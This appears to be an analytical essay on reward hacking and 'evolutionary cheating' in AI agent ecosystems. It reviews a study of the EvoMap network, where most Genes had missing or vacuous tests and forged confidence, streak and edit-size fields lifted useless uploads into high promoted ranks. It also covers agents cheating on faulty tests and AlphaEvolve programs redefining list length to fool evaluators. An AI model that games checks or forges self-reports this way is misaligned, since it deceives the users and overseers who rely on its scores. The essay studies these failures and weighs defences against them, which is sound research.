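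A few assets received most of the calls. Ye and colleagues grouped assets by the meaning of their summaries, and 59% were too unusual to fit any group. Among assets that were called, those in a group averaged 648 calls and the rest averaged 247. Yet an average of three calls is enough to reach the 99th percentile of promoted Capsules, so a small number of Capsules must have very high counts. Of the called assets in groups, 92.8% were older than 90% of the others in their group. The first asset that agents pick may keep getting calls because of its early start, but older assets have also had more time to collect them, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

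They also conclude that a high Intrinsic score determines which assets agents choose, but the evidence is fairly thin. They compared the scores of assets created before and after the first called asset in each group, and this comparison can't separate the effect of score from that of age.

Low reuse doesn't show that the work is bad. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the network has too few useful assets. But 73% of the assets were less than 30 days old at the time of the crawl, and users complained that they couldn't find assets or reach the Hub. One user claimed that the servers were down 20 hours a day.

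The lack of use does weaken the score, however. For 99% of assets, the Usage component was below 0.1 out of 1, which adds less than 3 points out of a possible 30. And 99% had no votes at all. Ye and colleagues estimated the weights from the scores they observed and got:

GDI = 0.35 × Intrinsic + 0.29 × Usage + 0.17 × Social + 0.10 × Freshness − 1.38

This equation accounts for 99.5% of the variation in GDI. The estimated weight of Intrinsic is 0.35, exactly as documented, although the paper describes the result as a departure from the documented formula, with an excessive reliance on Intrinsic. The Hub appears to apply roughly the published rule, and Intrinsic dominates because the components that depend on other agents have almost nothing to measure. The same rule might work much better on a network where agents regularly used and rated one another's work.

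### Who earns the credits

The Hub promoted 75% of all assets, and the top 10% of agents accounted for 82.1% of the promoted ones. Only 19% of agents had any asset that others called and reused. Only 18% of users' bounties had a winner, and the top 10% of agents took 74% of the credits.

These percentages probably don't refer to all 128,054 agents. Ye and colleagues give an average of 228 assets per agent in their discussion of promotion. With about 1.2 million promoted assets, that average is possible only if roughly 5,000 agents had promoted anything. If so, most registered agents publish nothing, and concentration across the whole network is even greater than the percentages suggest.

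Ye and colleagues say that agents get most of their credits from publishing repeatedly, not from reuse or bounties. That's plausible for a typical publisher, whose work nobody calls, but less certain for the network as a whole, and the study doesn't total the credits from each source. At 20 credits each, promotions would have earned publishers about 24 million. If agents called about 32,000 assets between 247 and 648 times each on average, at 2 credits per call (the lowest rate for a promoted asset with a GDI under 41), calls would have earned between 16 and 41 million. This is a rough calculation from published rates, but reuse may well have earned as many credits as publication, with nearly all of those reuse credits going to a few publishers.

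Submissions that won bounties had a slightly higher median GDI than the others, 38.7 against 35.5. Ye and colleagues suggest that the score may be a reasonable proxy for problem-solving ability. But the GDI helps determine the winner, along with a language model's assessment, past execution results and votes, so winners would have somewhat higher scores even if the GDI had nothing to do with ability.

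### Most Genes have no test that could fail

Evolver's main safeguard is the list of validation commands in each Gene, so Ye and colleagues audited those commands. They first used a program to look for commands that always succeed, such as printing "ok", asking for a software version, or checking that a value equals itself. A Gene failed this stage only if all its commands were of this kind. They then ran the undecided commands in an empty sandbox without the Capsule, reasoning that a real test should fail if the thing it tests isn't there.

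| Validation commands | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Trivial, matching a known pattern | 16.0% |
| Trivial, passing in the empty sandbox | 2.2% |
| Legitimate | 15.8% |

Only 34% of Genes have any test commands, and 18.2% of all Genes have only trivial ones, which is over half of the Genes with tests. The remaining 15.8% is a generous figure for Genes with nontrivial tests, because a command that fails without the Capsule may still be a poor test of it. Ye and colleagues call their pattern count a strict minimum for trivial tests. This is nearly right, but their rules also treat coding style checks as trivial, and these can fail on badly written code even if they don't show whether the code works.

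The study's audit supports the claim that 84.2% of Genes have no test that could catch a faulty Capsule. Of all Genes, 66.0% have no test and 18.2% have a trivial one. The abstract states that over 84% of approved assets bypass quality checks "using vacuous tests", but only the second group uses a vacuous test. The abstract also refers to approved assets, and the conclusion attributes the behavior to 84% of agents, whereas the audit covers Genes. A few agents publish most of the promoted work, so the share of agents who publish Genes without a real test could be very different from the share of such Genes.

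Ye and colleagues also don't compare the scores, promotion rates or call counts of Genes that have real tests with those of Genes that don't, so their audit doesn't show whether tested Genes do better on the network. If the untested Genes are mostly among the 98% of assets that nobody calls, they waste storage and credits but pass nothing on to other agents. If they include the few Capsules with hundreds of calls, the problem is much more serious.

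### Uploading invented metadata

Ye and colleagues forged self-reports to find out how much they matter. They registered new agents and published Capsules whose content came from the abstracts of academic papers. An abstract doesn't repair anything, so all of these Capsules were about equally useless. The Capsules differed mainly in their reported confidence, streak, size of edit, number of triggers and length of summary. Ye and colleagues repeated each combination about 30 times, using different abstracts to get past the Hub's filter for copies. They labeled each upload as a test because agents can't delete what they publish.

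In the worst version, the agent claimed a confidence of 0.10, no successes, and a 300-line edit across eight files, with one trigger and a 50-character summary. In the best version, it claimed a confidence of 0.99, ten successes in a row, and a five-line edit to one file, with five triggers and a 200-character summary. A middle version used what Ye and colleagues describe as the median values in their data.

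| Version | Intrinsic from the documented formula | Intrinsic on the Hub | GDI | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.175 | 0.182 | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| Median | 0.778 | 0.602 | 38.6 | 65.0 |
| Optimal | 0.914 | 0.649 | 40.2 | 75.3 |

The invented facts moved useless Capsules from the bottom of the promoted range to above three quarters of it. The optimal version scored only 1.6 points higher than the "median" version, but the "median" version was probably better than typical. Its reported streak was 323 successes, while another table in the study gives the median streak as 4. (Its confidence and summary length also differ from the medians in that table, so the values may be averages.) With a streak of 4 and everything else the same, the GDI was 35.4, at about the 47th percentile. The optimal version scored almost 5 points and 28 percentiles higher than that.

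Ye and colleagues report Intrinsic and GDI for many versions, and the pairs lie almost exactly on a straight line:

GDI = 17.5 + 35 × Intrinsic

The slope of 35 matches the documented weight of 0.35, since Intrinsic runs from 0 to 1 and the GDI from 0 to 100. A new upload receives the other 17.5 points regardless of its self-reports. Ye and colleagues don't say where these points come from, although Freshness alone could supply up to 15 under the official weights. On this line, an upload reaches the threshold of 25 when Intrinsic is (25 − 17.5)/35, or about 0.21. The worst version, with nearly every field at its least favorable value, had an Intrinsic score of 0.18. A publisher therefore needs to claim very little to qualify, and needs the optimal version only if it wants a high rank.

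Edit size had the largest effect of any field. Changing only that field from its best to its worst value lowered the GDI from 40.2 to 36.0. Doing the same with each of the other fields lowered it to 36.8 for triggers, 37.2 for summary length, 37.5 for the streak and 37.8 for confidence. The effects seem to just add up, although Ye and colleagues say the fields "compound". The five separate losses in Intrinsic total 0.455, and worsening all five fields at once lowered it by 0.467.

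The experiment reproduces the first two conditions of evolutionary cheating in a controlled setting, since certain facts repeatedly raised the score without improving the work. It reproduces the third only partly. Ye and colleagues say the Hub had promoted the uploads before they read the scores, so other agents could find the uploads, but they don't report that any agent used or built on one. The uploads were also labelled as tests, so they weren't a fair trial of whether agents would do so.

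### Numbers that don't fit

The documented formula doesn't reproduce the Intrinsic scores on the Hub. For the optimal version, it gives

⅙ × (0.99 + 1 + 0.995 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.914

where the last term is the starting reputation of 50. Ye and colleagues measured 0.649. The median version also scored well below the formula's result, while the worst version scored slightly above it. The individual fields are off too. By the formula, losing the entire streak should cost slightly more than inflating the edit (0.167 against 0.166), but on the Hub it cost 0.077 against 0.122.

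The discount described on EvoMap's reputation page doesn't explain this gap. For a new agent with a reputation of 50, the Hub counts self-reported values at only 65%. If this applied to all five fields, the three versions would score about 0.14, 0.53 and 0.62. These scores are all below the measured values, and the worst version fits less well than it did without the discount. The Hub evidently used some other rule at the time of the experiment, and the gap remains unexplained. It doesn't undermine the main result, because Ye and colleagues measured the effect of the forged fields directly on the Hub.

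The worst version had a GDI of 23.9, below the promotion threshold of 25, even though the scores were supposedly taken after promotion. Scores can fall later as Freshness declines, and 1.6% of promoted Capsules in the crawl were at or below this level, so these uploads may have qualified and then dropped. Or Ye and colleagues may have read some scores while the uploads were still candidates.

EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism*, another undated page, lists more conditions than the study does, which makes the puzzle worse. Besides the GDI of 25, automatic promotion requires an Intrinsic score of at least 0.4, a confidence of at least 0.5, a streak of at least 1 and a publisher reputation of at least 30. The worst version fails four of these five conditions, so the Hub should never have promoted it if these rules were in force during the experiment. EvoMap may have added them later, in which case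 the gate is now stricter than the one Ye and colleagues studied. On the line above, an Intrinsic score of 0.4 corresponds to a GDI of 31.5, which is higher than the required 25.

Even the stricter gate relies heavily on self-reports. A new agent meets the reputation requirement on its first day, and it can type in a confidence of 0.9 and a streak of 2. The page adds one condition that depends on other agents: a majority of those who ran the validation must not have reported a failure. As worded, an upload that nobody has run would meet this condition, and two thirds of Genes in the crawl had no commands to run.

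### Agents, operators or software defaults

Ye and colleagues have only a snapshot of what was on the Hub, so their data can't support their claim that agents learn to bypass the test requirement. To show learning, they would need to follow the same agents over time and find more empty tests after earlier ones had succeeded.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that the missing or trivial commands are software defaults. The sample upload in EvoMap's own integration guide contains a Gene with no validation commands, so an agent that followed the guide and copied the sample would add to the 66.0% without trying to evade a check. This doesn't explain the 18.2% with trivial commands, though a template in some popular client could.

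The other is that human operators mass-produce uploads. CodaOne's *evomap-MassPublisher* advertises a third-party tool that generates over a thousand uploads per run, adjusts them to the promotion rules and publishes them automatically. The example figures in EvoMap's *Homepage Data Explained* include 138,783 new assets in 24 hours. If that is a real reading, the number of assets added in one day was almost a tenth of the number in the crawl. A handful of people with such tools could produce most of the patterns that Ye and colleagues found, including the concentration of promotions, without any agent discovering anything. But neither page shows how much of the crawl came from such operators.

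There is also little direct evidence of forged metadata outside the experiment. Only six promoted Capsules matched the optimal version in every field. They averaged a GDI of 43.5 and three calls, near the top of the network, but six Capsules are too few to show how the score behaves in general. Another 1.4% of promoted Capsules reported an edit as small as the optimal one. Some of these reports may be false, but many real bugs need only a one-line fix, and the Hub has no record that would distinguish real fixes from false reports. The small number of exact matches is also weak evidence that forgery is rare, because a forger doesn't need to match the optimal version in every field.

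Ye and colleagues plan to release the crawl, which may contain enough data to separate some of these explanations. It records who published each asset, when, and often with which language model. If a software default is responsible, the same trivial command should appear word for word in the uploads of many unrelated owners, starting on the day a new version of the client came out. If bulk publishing is responsible, a few accounts should have long runs of uploads with near-identical fields. If agents learned from the score, an agent whose first uploads ranked poorly should then report smaller edits and write longer summaries, approaching 200 characters.

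## When cheating costs less than good work

Whoever wrote the empty tests on EvoMap, they cost almost nothing to produce, and Ye and colleagues say that agents face no penalty for them. A real test takes effort to write, and the work might fail it. This suggests an economic explanation for evolutionary cheating:

1. A system keeps or pays for work according to its quality signal.
2. Producers can raise the signal for less than good work would cost them.
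3. Nobody independent checks the work.
4. So the system favors cheating.

The argument fits EvoMap fairly well, but there are serious objections to every step.

### Objections to the argument

People often have reasons to do good work that are unrelated to a score. An EvoMap agent usually writes a patch because its owner has a problem, and the owner wants the error fixed whatever score the patch gets. The rewards may also be too small to matter. One EvoMap user complained that few people would take part if points were only points. According to EvoMap's *Credits & Billing Explained*, only verified creators can turn credits into money, and only credits earned from marketplace sales and bounties. So the network probably contains a good deal of honest work even though its score is weak. But these reasons don't stop someone who publishes purely to collect credits, and that person's uploads go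 into the same registry as everyone else's.

Faking a signal doesn't always take less effort than earning it. A language model can write a correct retry routine in seconds, so cheating on an easy task saves very little work. If the tests are thorough enough, fixing the bug may be the easiest way to pass them. But good work takes more effort as tasks get harder, while falsely reporting a confidence of 0.99 takes the same effort for a one-line fix as for a new database engine. Self-reports are therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where users probably need them most.

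Users also check work by using it. Someone who downloads a useless patch soon finds that the error is still there, and can avoid that publisher in future. Many ordinary markets rely on this kind of check, but it hardly works on EvoMap, where agents rarely download one another's work and the Hub pays for promotion before anyone has tried it. Even rare checks can deter cheating, though, if the penalty is large enough.

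The last objection is that agents sometimes decline to cheat even when cheating would be rewarded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Of 60 gpt-5.6-luna agents that worked alone, only four cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even though its team's record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed. These results show that agents don't always cheat when cheating is easy, but the only reward for cheating was the label "accepted", and agents might behave differently with credits at stake and no explicit rule.

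Selection can favor cheating even when most agents are honest. Suppose a harness gave Vaid's problems to 60 lone agents and kept only the code that passed every test. It would discard about 56 honest attempts and keep four cheats. This case is extreme because honest work had essentially no way to pass, and honest agents would do much better on an ordinary task. On a network, an operator can also choose a model that goes along with cheating, or type in the false metadata without asking any model. The argument should therefore conclude that easy, unchecked cheating gives cheats an advantage only after some agent or person has produced them.

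### Signals that bad producers can afford

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained when buyers can trust a signal that sellers choose for themselves. In his example, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. They offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs 1 for less productive workers and ½ for more productive workers, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job.

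The less productive workers skip education if 2 − y* < 1, which means that y* must be more than 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. It works because the weaker workers would have to spend more on education than they would gain in wages. In general, if g is the reward for a good signal, the signal separates good producers from bad ones only if:

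cost to good producers < g < cost to bad producers

On EvoMap, a false claim takes less effort than an honest one. To report ten successes in a row, an honest publisher has to run the routine ten times, while a dishonest one only has to type the number. Since both can make the claim, it is very weak evidence of the quality of the work.

EvoMap charges publishers with bad records more. In an example on its reputation page, publishing costs 1 credit with an excellent record, 2 with an average one and up to 6 with a poor one. Spence's theory calls for this kind of cost difference, but 6 credits is much less than the 20 that a promotion earns. The record also depends on promotions and GDI scores, so false metadata could lower the fee. Raising the fee to 25 credits for everyone would make promotion unprofitable for cheats, but it would also drive away honest publishers who expect no other income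 from their work.

Better signals require almost no extra effort from publishers of working software. One such signal is whether a routine succeeds when unrelated agents run it on their own tasks. To earn it, the publisher of a useless routine would have to make the routine work or recruit accomplices to say that it did.

### What makes a cheat cheap

Cheating saves the most work when producers write their own evidence. On EvoMap, a publisher sets all five self-reported fields in the same upload request, so forging five is hardly more work than forging one. According to EvoMap's guide for agents, leaving out the EvolutionEvent brings a 6.7% GDI penalty. But the publisher writes this record too, so a made-up one would avoid the penalty.

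The timing of the reward also matters. With a publishing fee of 2 credits and a reward of 20 for promotion, an upload that nobody ever uses earns a profit of 18. If the 20 credits came only after an unrelated agent had used the work successfully, the same upload would lose 2. Paying for each download would be a weaker fix, because users download a routine before they find out whether it works. However, a new registry has a good reason to pay early, because it needs something to offer before it can attract users, and publishers may not want to wait.

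When a scoring rule is visible, producers can see exactly what to fake. Ye and colleagues worked out the best false values from EvoMap's published formula. Even an honest agent may learn which values score well, because EvoMap advises newcomers in its guide to study three to five promoted Capsules, including their summary lengths, confidence values and edit sizes, to learn what high-quality work looks like.

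Two of Vaid's experiments suggest that information about what the system accepts, or how to cheat, affects behavior. When lone agents read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of team agents, who had an empty team record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat with no author attached raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The example saved them the work of finding a cheat, but it may also have made cheating seem more acceptable.

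Cheating takes even less effort if agents can edit the scorer, since one edit can raise the score on every task at once. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox where the agent runs. Hiding everything that might help an agent cheat would also make honest improvement harder. Shah and Kathrotia report that the search for a better harness stalls near its starting point when the optimizer gets only scores or short summaries, and does better with full logs and earlier code, which help it find recurring faults.

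Finally, making a claim usually takes less work than checking it. To verify a report of ten successes, someone has to rebuild the right environment, obtain the files and run the routine ten times. The expense limits how much checking gets done, so operators may have to settle for a small sample.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a cheat earns g if it succeeds, someone detects it with probability q, and the producer then loses the reward and pays a penalty F. If the cheat costs nothing to make, its expected profit is (1 − q)g − qF. Cheating loses money on average when:

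qF > (1 − q)g

With EvoMap's promotion reward of 20 credits and an illustrative detection rate of 5%, the condition is 0.05F > 19, so the penalty must exceed 380 credits. At that detection rate, a producer who keeps cheating succeeds an average of 19 times before getting caught and earns 19 × 20 = 380 credits, which the penalty has to offset.

| Chance of detection | Average successes before the first detection | Penalty must exceed |
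|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,980 credits |
| 5% | 19 | 380 credits |
| 10% | 9 | 180 credits |
| 25% | 3 | 60 credits |
| 50% | 1 | 20 credits |

A publishing fee helps a little. If every upload costs 2 credits, the required penalty at 5% detection falls from 380 to 340.

The condition compares cheating with doing nothing, but a producer could also do honest work. If honest work always earns g and costs c, its profit is g − c, and it beats cheating when:

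q(F + g) > c

If an honest routine costs the equivalent of 10 credits to produce, a penalty of just over 180 credits makes honesty the better choice at 5% detection. If it costs 20, the penalty must exceed 380. If it costs more than 20, no agent would produce it for the promotion reward, so the realistic choice is between cheating and doing nothing, and the penalty must still exceed 380.

Very rare checks can deter cheating in theory if the penalty is large enough, but they must also be accurate, because honest publishers pay the penalty when they are wrongly flagged. With a penalty of 380 credits, wrongly flagging 1% of honest uploads reduces an honest publisher's expected income from 20 credits to 16. Wrongly flagging 5% reduces it to zero, even before the cost of the work, so honest publishers would have no reason to take part.

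### Penalties that a new identity can escape

A penalty can't exceed what a cheating agent has to lose. Ye and colleagues report that a new EvoMap agent starts with 200 credits, well short of 380. If the network can do no more than seize those credits, cheating becomes unprofitable only when the chance of detection exceeds 20/(20 + 200), or about 9%.

Even this is too optimistic. In the version of registration that EvoMap's guide describes, a single request creates an agent with no credits, and the user gets the 200 credits only after registering an account. An unclaimed agent therefore has no starting balance to seize. An operator who has claimed an agent and loses the 200 credits could get another 200 by opening a new account. The real deterrent is therefore the smaller of the official penalty and the cost of replacing the identity. If a replacement costs the equivalent of one credit, deterrence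 requires a detection rate above 20/21, or about 95%.

Creating a new identity on EvoMap takes some effort. According to EvoMap's *Platform Overview*, a person needs an invite code and a verified email address to open an account, or can sign in with Google. The free plan allows three agents. These limits would slow down someone who wanted thousands of identities, but Ye and colleagues registered new ones throughout their forgery experiment. The guide lists accidental registration among beginners' mistakes, because an agent that doesn't keep its ID is registered as a new agent each time it contacts the Hub. EvoMap also gives 50 credits for a referral and 100 to the newcomer. If operators can refer their own accounts, they could profit from creating new identities.

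In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick model players who repeatedly meet strangers, decide whether to cooperate, and can change their names at any time. If everyone treated newcomers as well as established players, a player could cheat and return under a new name with a clean record. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built up a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are also treated worse, because other players can't distinguish them from returning cheats.

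They also discuss ways to avoid these dues. An entry fee makes it costly to start over, but it keeps out honest people who expect to gain little. Another option is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, which requires a trusted party to make sure nobody gets two.

On EvoMap, a new agent can't claim bounties of 10 credits or more until its reputation reaches 65, and a good record doesn't count in full until the agent has published 30 times. But an agent can earn the 20-credit promotion reward from its first upload, so these restrictions don't protect the part of the system that is easiest to exploit.

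Some of EvoMap's rules are also lenient toward disposable identities. For an agent's first five publications, EvoMap halves the reputation penalties for rejected and withdrawn work. Accumulated penalties, such as those for repeated violations, shrink by 3% a day, so 30 points fall to about 2 after 90 days. EvoMap does this so that an honest publisher doesn't suffer forever for a mistake. That's reasonable for publishers who keep their identities, but a cheat can start over under a new one instead of waiting 90 days. An established publisher whose uploads have all been withdrawn falls to a reputation of 25, where EvoMap halves its credit income, while a new agent starts at 50. These penalties can discourage a publisher with a reputation of 80 from turning dishonest, but they do little to stop someone who never planned to keep the same identity.

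### A model of what evaluation leaves out

Besides faking work, agents can do real work but neglect the parts that nobody scores. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that such neglect is unavoidable whenever evaluation is incomplete. They adapt a result from economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort toward the ones that are easy to measure.

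Their main result rests on four assumptions:

- The quality of work has N separate dimensions, such as correctness and readability, and N is at least 2.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N.
- The agent's behavior responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.

The designer gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a reward weight rᵢ. Wang and Huang use λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent instead of the designer's goal. The agent then acts as if the weights were:

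measured dimensions: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured dimensions: (1 − λ)wᵢ

A further assumption is that extra effort on a dimension always helps, but by less and less. Under these conditions, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the designer would want, and usually puts in less. The proof is by contradiction. Unmeasured dimensions have the lowest weights relative to their true importance, so if the agent put too much effort into one of them, it would also have to put too much into everything else, which would exceed its budget.

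Suppose a coding agent has 100 minutes to divide between passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and writing readable code, which it doesn't. The two are equally valuable, and the quality of each is the square root of the minutes spent on it. The designer would want 50 minutes on each, for a total value of 14.1. If λ is 0.5 and both w and r are 1, the agent spends 80 minutes on tests and 20 on readability, and the value falls to 13.4, a loss of about 5%. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99 minutes on tests, and the loss is about 23%.

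An agent that splits its time 80/20 gets a higher test score than one that splits it 50/50, but its work is worth less overall. If a harness chose between them by test score, the 80/20 agent would meet all three conditions for an evolutionary cheat, even though neither agent has lied.

### Whether the result survives weaker assumptions

If λ is zero, the agent uses the designer's weights and the distortion disappears. Wang and Huang rule this out, arguing that alignment training would be useless if evaluation didn't affect behavior. This doesn't quite follow, because earlier training could give an agent good habits that it keeps when it later faces a flawed score. Claude's refusal to exploit the faulty tests might be an example, though 84 cases on one kind of task can't show that its λ is zero in general.

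The distortion gets smaller if the dimensions are related. For instance, reading the code carefully may improve both test results and readability, so an agent that optimizes only for tests will also produce some readability. Wang and Huang say that some neglect remains as long as the overlap is imperfect, but they don't work this case out in detail. They accept that their result doesn't apply if the evaluation covers every dimension, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general. Their statement of the result also omits a small exception. If the designer would put the entire budget into one measured dimension, the agent can make the same choice and nothing is lost.

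The assumption about incomplete measurement causes a bigger problem. Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as a severe loss of information because it compresses N dimensions into one number. But in their model the designer's goal is also one number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. A score equal to that sum would cause no distortion, since the agent could raise it only by serving the goal. Distortion depends on whether the score gives the right weight to everything the designer values, not on how many numbers it contains. Most real scores probably get the weights wrong, but Wang and Huang assume this rather than prove it.

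The result also depends on the agent being able to adjust its effort by any amount. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues that guarantees an informative, unhackable proxy covers only finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one of its conditions to require that the policies' lists of visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one line. The lists for two policies always do. If one of the two is truly better, an informative proxy must either rank them correctly or reverse them. With a third policy off the line, a proxy can rank the worst policy last and tie the other two, which loses information but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A harness that compares one parent with one child can't use this compromise, but one that compares a larger archive might be able to. Wang and Huang's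 agent can divide its time in infinitely many ways, so its designer can't use the compromise either.

### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents with many tools. It adds a fifth assumption, that a fixed share of tool pairs interact and that each interacting pair creates a new dimension of quality. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls toward zero.

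Suppose every pair of tools interacts and evaluators can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are 55 dimensions and 50 checks, so coverage is about 91%. With 100 tools, there are 5,050 dimensions and 500 checks, and coverage falls to about 10%. But the share of interacting pairs might shrink as the toolbox grows. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluators could keep up.

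Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls. Their proof relies on their first result, which shows that neglect exists but not that it grows as coverage falls. Their own model provides a counterexample. Suppose the coding agent again has λ = 0.5, but quality has 100 equally valuable dimensions, and evaluators measure one and reward it at its true weight. The agent puts slightly too much effort into that dimension and divides the rest evenly. The loss is about 0.5%, compared with 5% when evaluators measured one of two dimensions.

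The loss becomes severe if the evaluation puts far too much weight on the little it measures, rising to about 80% when the one measured dimension gets a reward weight of 100 instead of 1. EvoMap looks more like this high-weight case, because a few reported numbers largely decide whether an upload earns the whole promotion reward.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, agents will start spending effort on making their work harder to evaluate, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved this. They leave experimental tests to future work, along with versions of the model with several agents or more than one round.

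## How selection keeps and accumulates cheats

Once a cheat exists, selection can make it common even if no agent is scheming. Suppose 100 variants of the bug-fixing agent compete, and one has a repair routine that tends to return canned answers. That variant's descendants take over if they inherit the routine and the system keeps them more often than it keeps honest variants.

If the system keeps cheats k times as often as honest variants, each round multiplies the odds of cheats to honest variants by k:

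odds after n rounds = starting odds × kⁿ

One cheat among 100 variants gives starting odds of 1/99. If the system keeps cheats four times as often as other variants (k = 4), the odds after four rounds are 1/99 × 4⁴, or about 2.6 to 1. The share of cheats rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39% and then 72%. The fourfold advantage is only an illustration, but if the system keeps cheats just 10% more often, they still become the majority after 49 rounds.

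Imperfect checks slow this growth but may not stop it. If a check removes half of the remaining cheats each round, a fourfold advantage becomes twofold, and cheats need seven rounds instead of four to reach a majority. Cheats become rarer only if the check removes more than three quarters of them each round.

The formula assumes that every copy of a cheat still cheats, that no new cheats appear, and that the first cheat doesn't vanish by chance. Real systems also select in different ways. A gate that keeps only the top scorer lets a cheat take over in one round. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select parents with few offspring, so a single successful cheat spreads less abruptly. But the cheat's offspring inherit its high score and start with no offspring of their own, so the lineage can keep growing.

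### When selection improves real quality

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes made during copying. Let wᵢ be the number of copies that variant i leaves in the next round, Gᵢ how well it serves the goal, and ΔGᵢ the average difference between its copies and itself. Bars mark averages over all variants, and E also means an average. The change in average quality is then:

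ΔḠ = Cov(w, G)/w̄ + E(w ΔG)/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, G), is positive if better variants tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the effect of edits, with more weight on variants that leave more copies.

If the system copies variants in proportion to their quality signal S, the first term becomes Cov(S, G)/S̄. Selection therefore improves real quality G only to the extent that S covaries with it.

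Suppose three variants pass the tests for 20, 30 and 40 bugs. The first two fix all of those bugs, but the third is a cheat that fixes only 10, so the three fix 20 bugs on average. If the system makes exact copies in proportion to the scores, that average falls to 18.9. Without the cheat, the same rule would raise the average of the other two from 25 to 26.

The covariance can change during a run even if the scoring rule stays the same. At first, variants may differ mainly in how well they repair code, so their scores are a good measure of that ability. Once they have all inherited the same good repair routine, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from cheats and luck.

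The second term is a reason for optimism, because a language model can propose a sensible edit that improves an agent even if selection contributes nothing. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, a single rewrite of a whole harness, with no validation, raised the number of solved tasks from 2 to 17 out of 40 that the optimizer had not seen. A version that had to pass validation one module at a time solved 16, though it used only about a tenth as many tokens per task. Cheating doesn't have to grow over a run either, and reward hacking fell in AIDE².

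However, Shah and Kathrotia also cite an experiment in which unrestricted evolution achieved the highest score on its development tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks. The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict which of these outcomes a particular system will get. It only shows that someone would have to measure how well the signal tracks real quality among the current variants and the average effect of the edits.

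### Lucky winners

The highest score in a large group usually belongs to a variant that is both good and lucky. Suppose the real quality of 100 variants follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each measured score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best score will be about 3.55 above average. But a variant's expected real quality is only half as far above average as its score, since quality and error contribute equally to the spread:

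expected share of the lead due to quality = 1²/(1² + 1²) = ½

So the winner is really about 1.77 better than average, and the other half of its measured lead is error. If the harness could measure real quality, the best variant would be about 2.51 above average, so selecting on the noisy score still achieves roughly 70% of the possible gain.

Testing each variant on more independent tasks reduces the share of the lead that comes from error, but testing more variants doesn't. With four times as many tasks per variant, the variance of the error falls to a quarter, and error accounts for only 20% of the lead.

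A variant that wins by luck isn't an evolutionary cheat, but it can still hold back honest variants if the harness stores its lucky score and requires every new variant to beat it. In the example, a new variant with average luck would need a real quality of 3.55 to match the stored score of a winner whose real quality is about 1.77.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot may include some of this luck. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the system used to choose it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the measured improvement was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark, 16.5 points instead of 24. An agent that solves 30.7% of all tasks would typically score about 6.5 points above or below that on a random set of 50, so luck could explain most of the gap between the best agent's two scores. The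 agent may also have fit those 50 tasks unusually well.

Users of AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, also have trouble recognizing lucky results. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score under an evaluation function that the user supplies. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. Users looked at the score chart to judge whether the latest gains were larger than chance or rounding error could produce. One couldn't tell whether a result was a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy. This may not matter in mathematics, because a lucky arrangement of spheres that passes an exact check is still valid. It matters if the user expects the program that found the arrangement to work on other problems.

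### Cheats that researchers caught

The mathematicians also ran into many cheats. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but its programs create the objects that the function examines. One program defined its own type of list and redefined the list's length, so an evaluator that checks the length gets whatever answer AlphaEvolve wrote into the program. In earlier tests inside Google DeepMind, some programs returned an unexpected type of value that made the evaluator wrongly give a high score.

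Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but give no rate. Their interface includes a second agent that looks for known loopholes before a run begins. This agent caught common ones, but new hacks often emerged during the search. One user said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Many users therefore ran a short experiment first to see what it exploited, then fixed the evaluation before a longer run.

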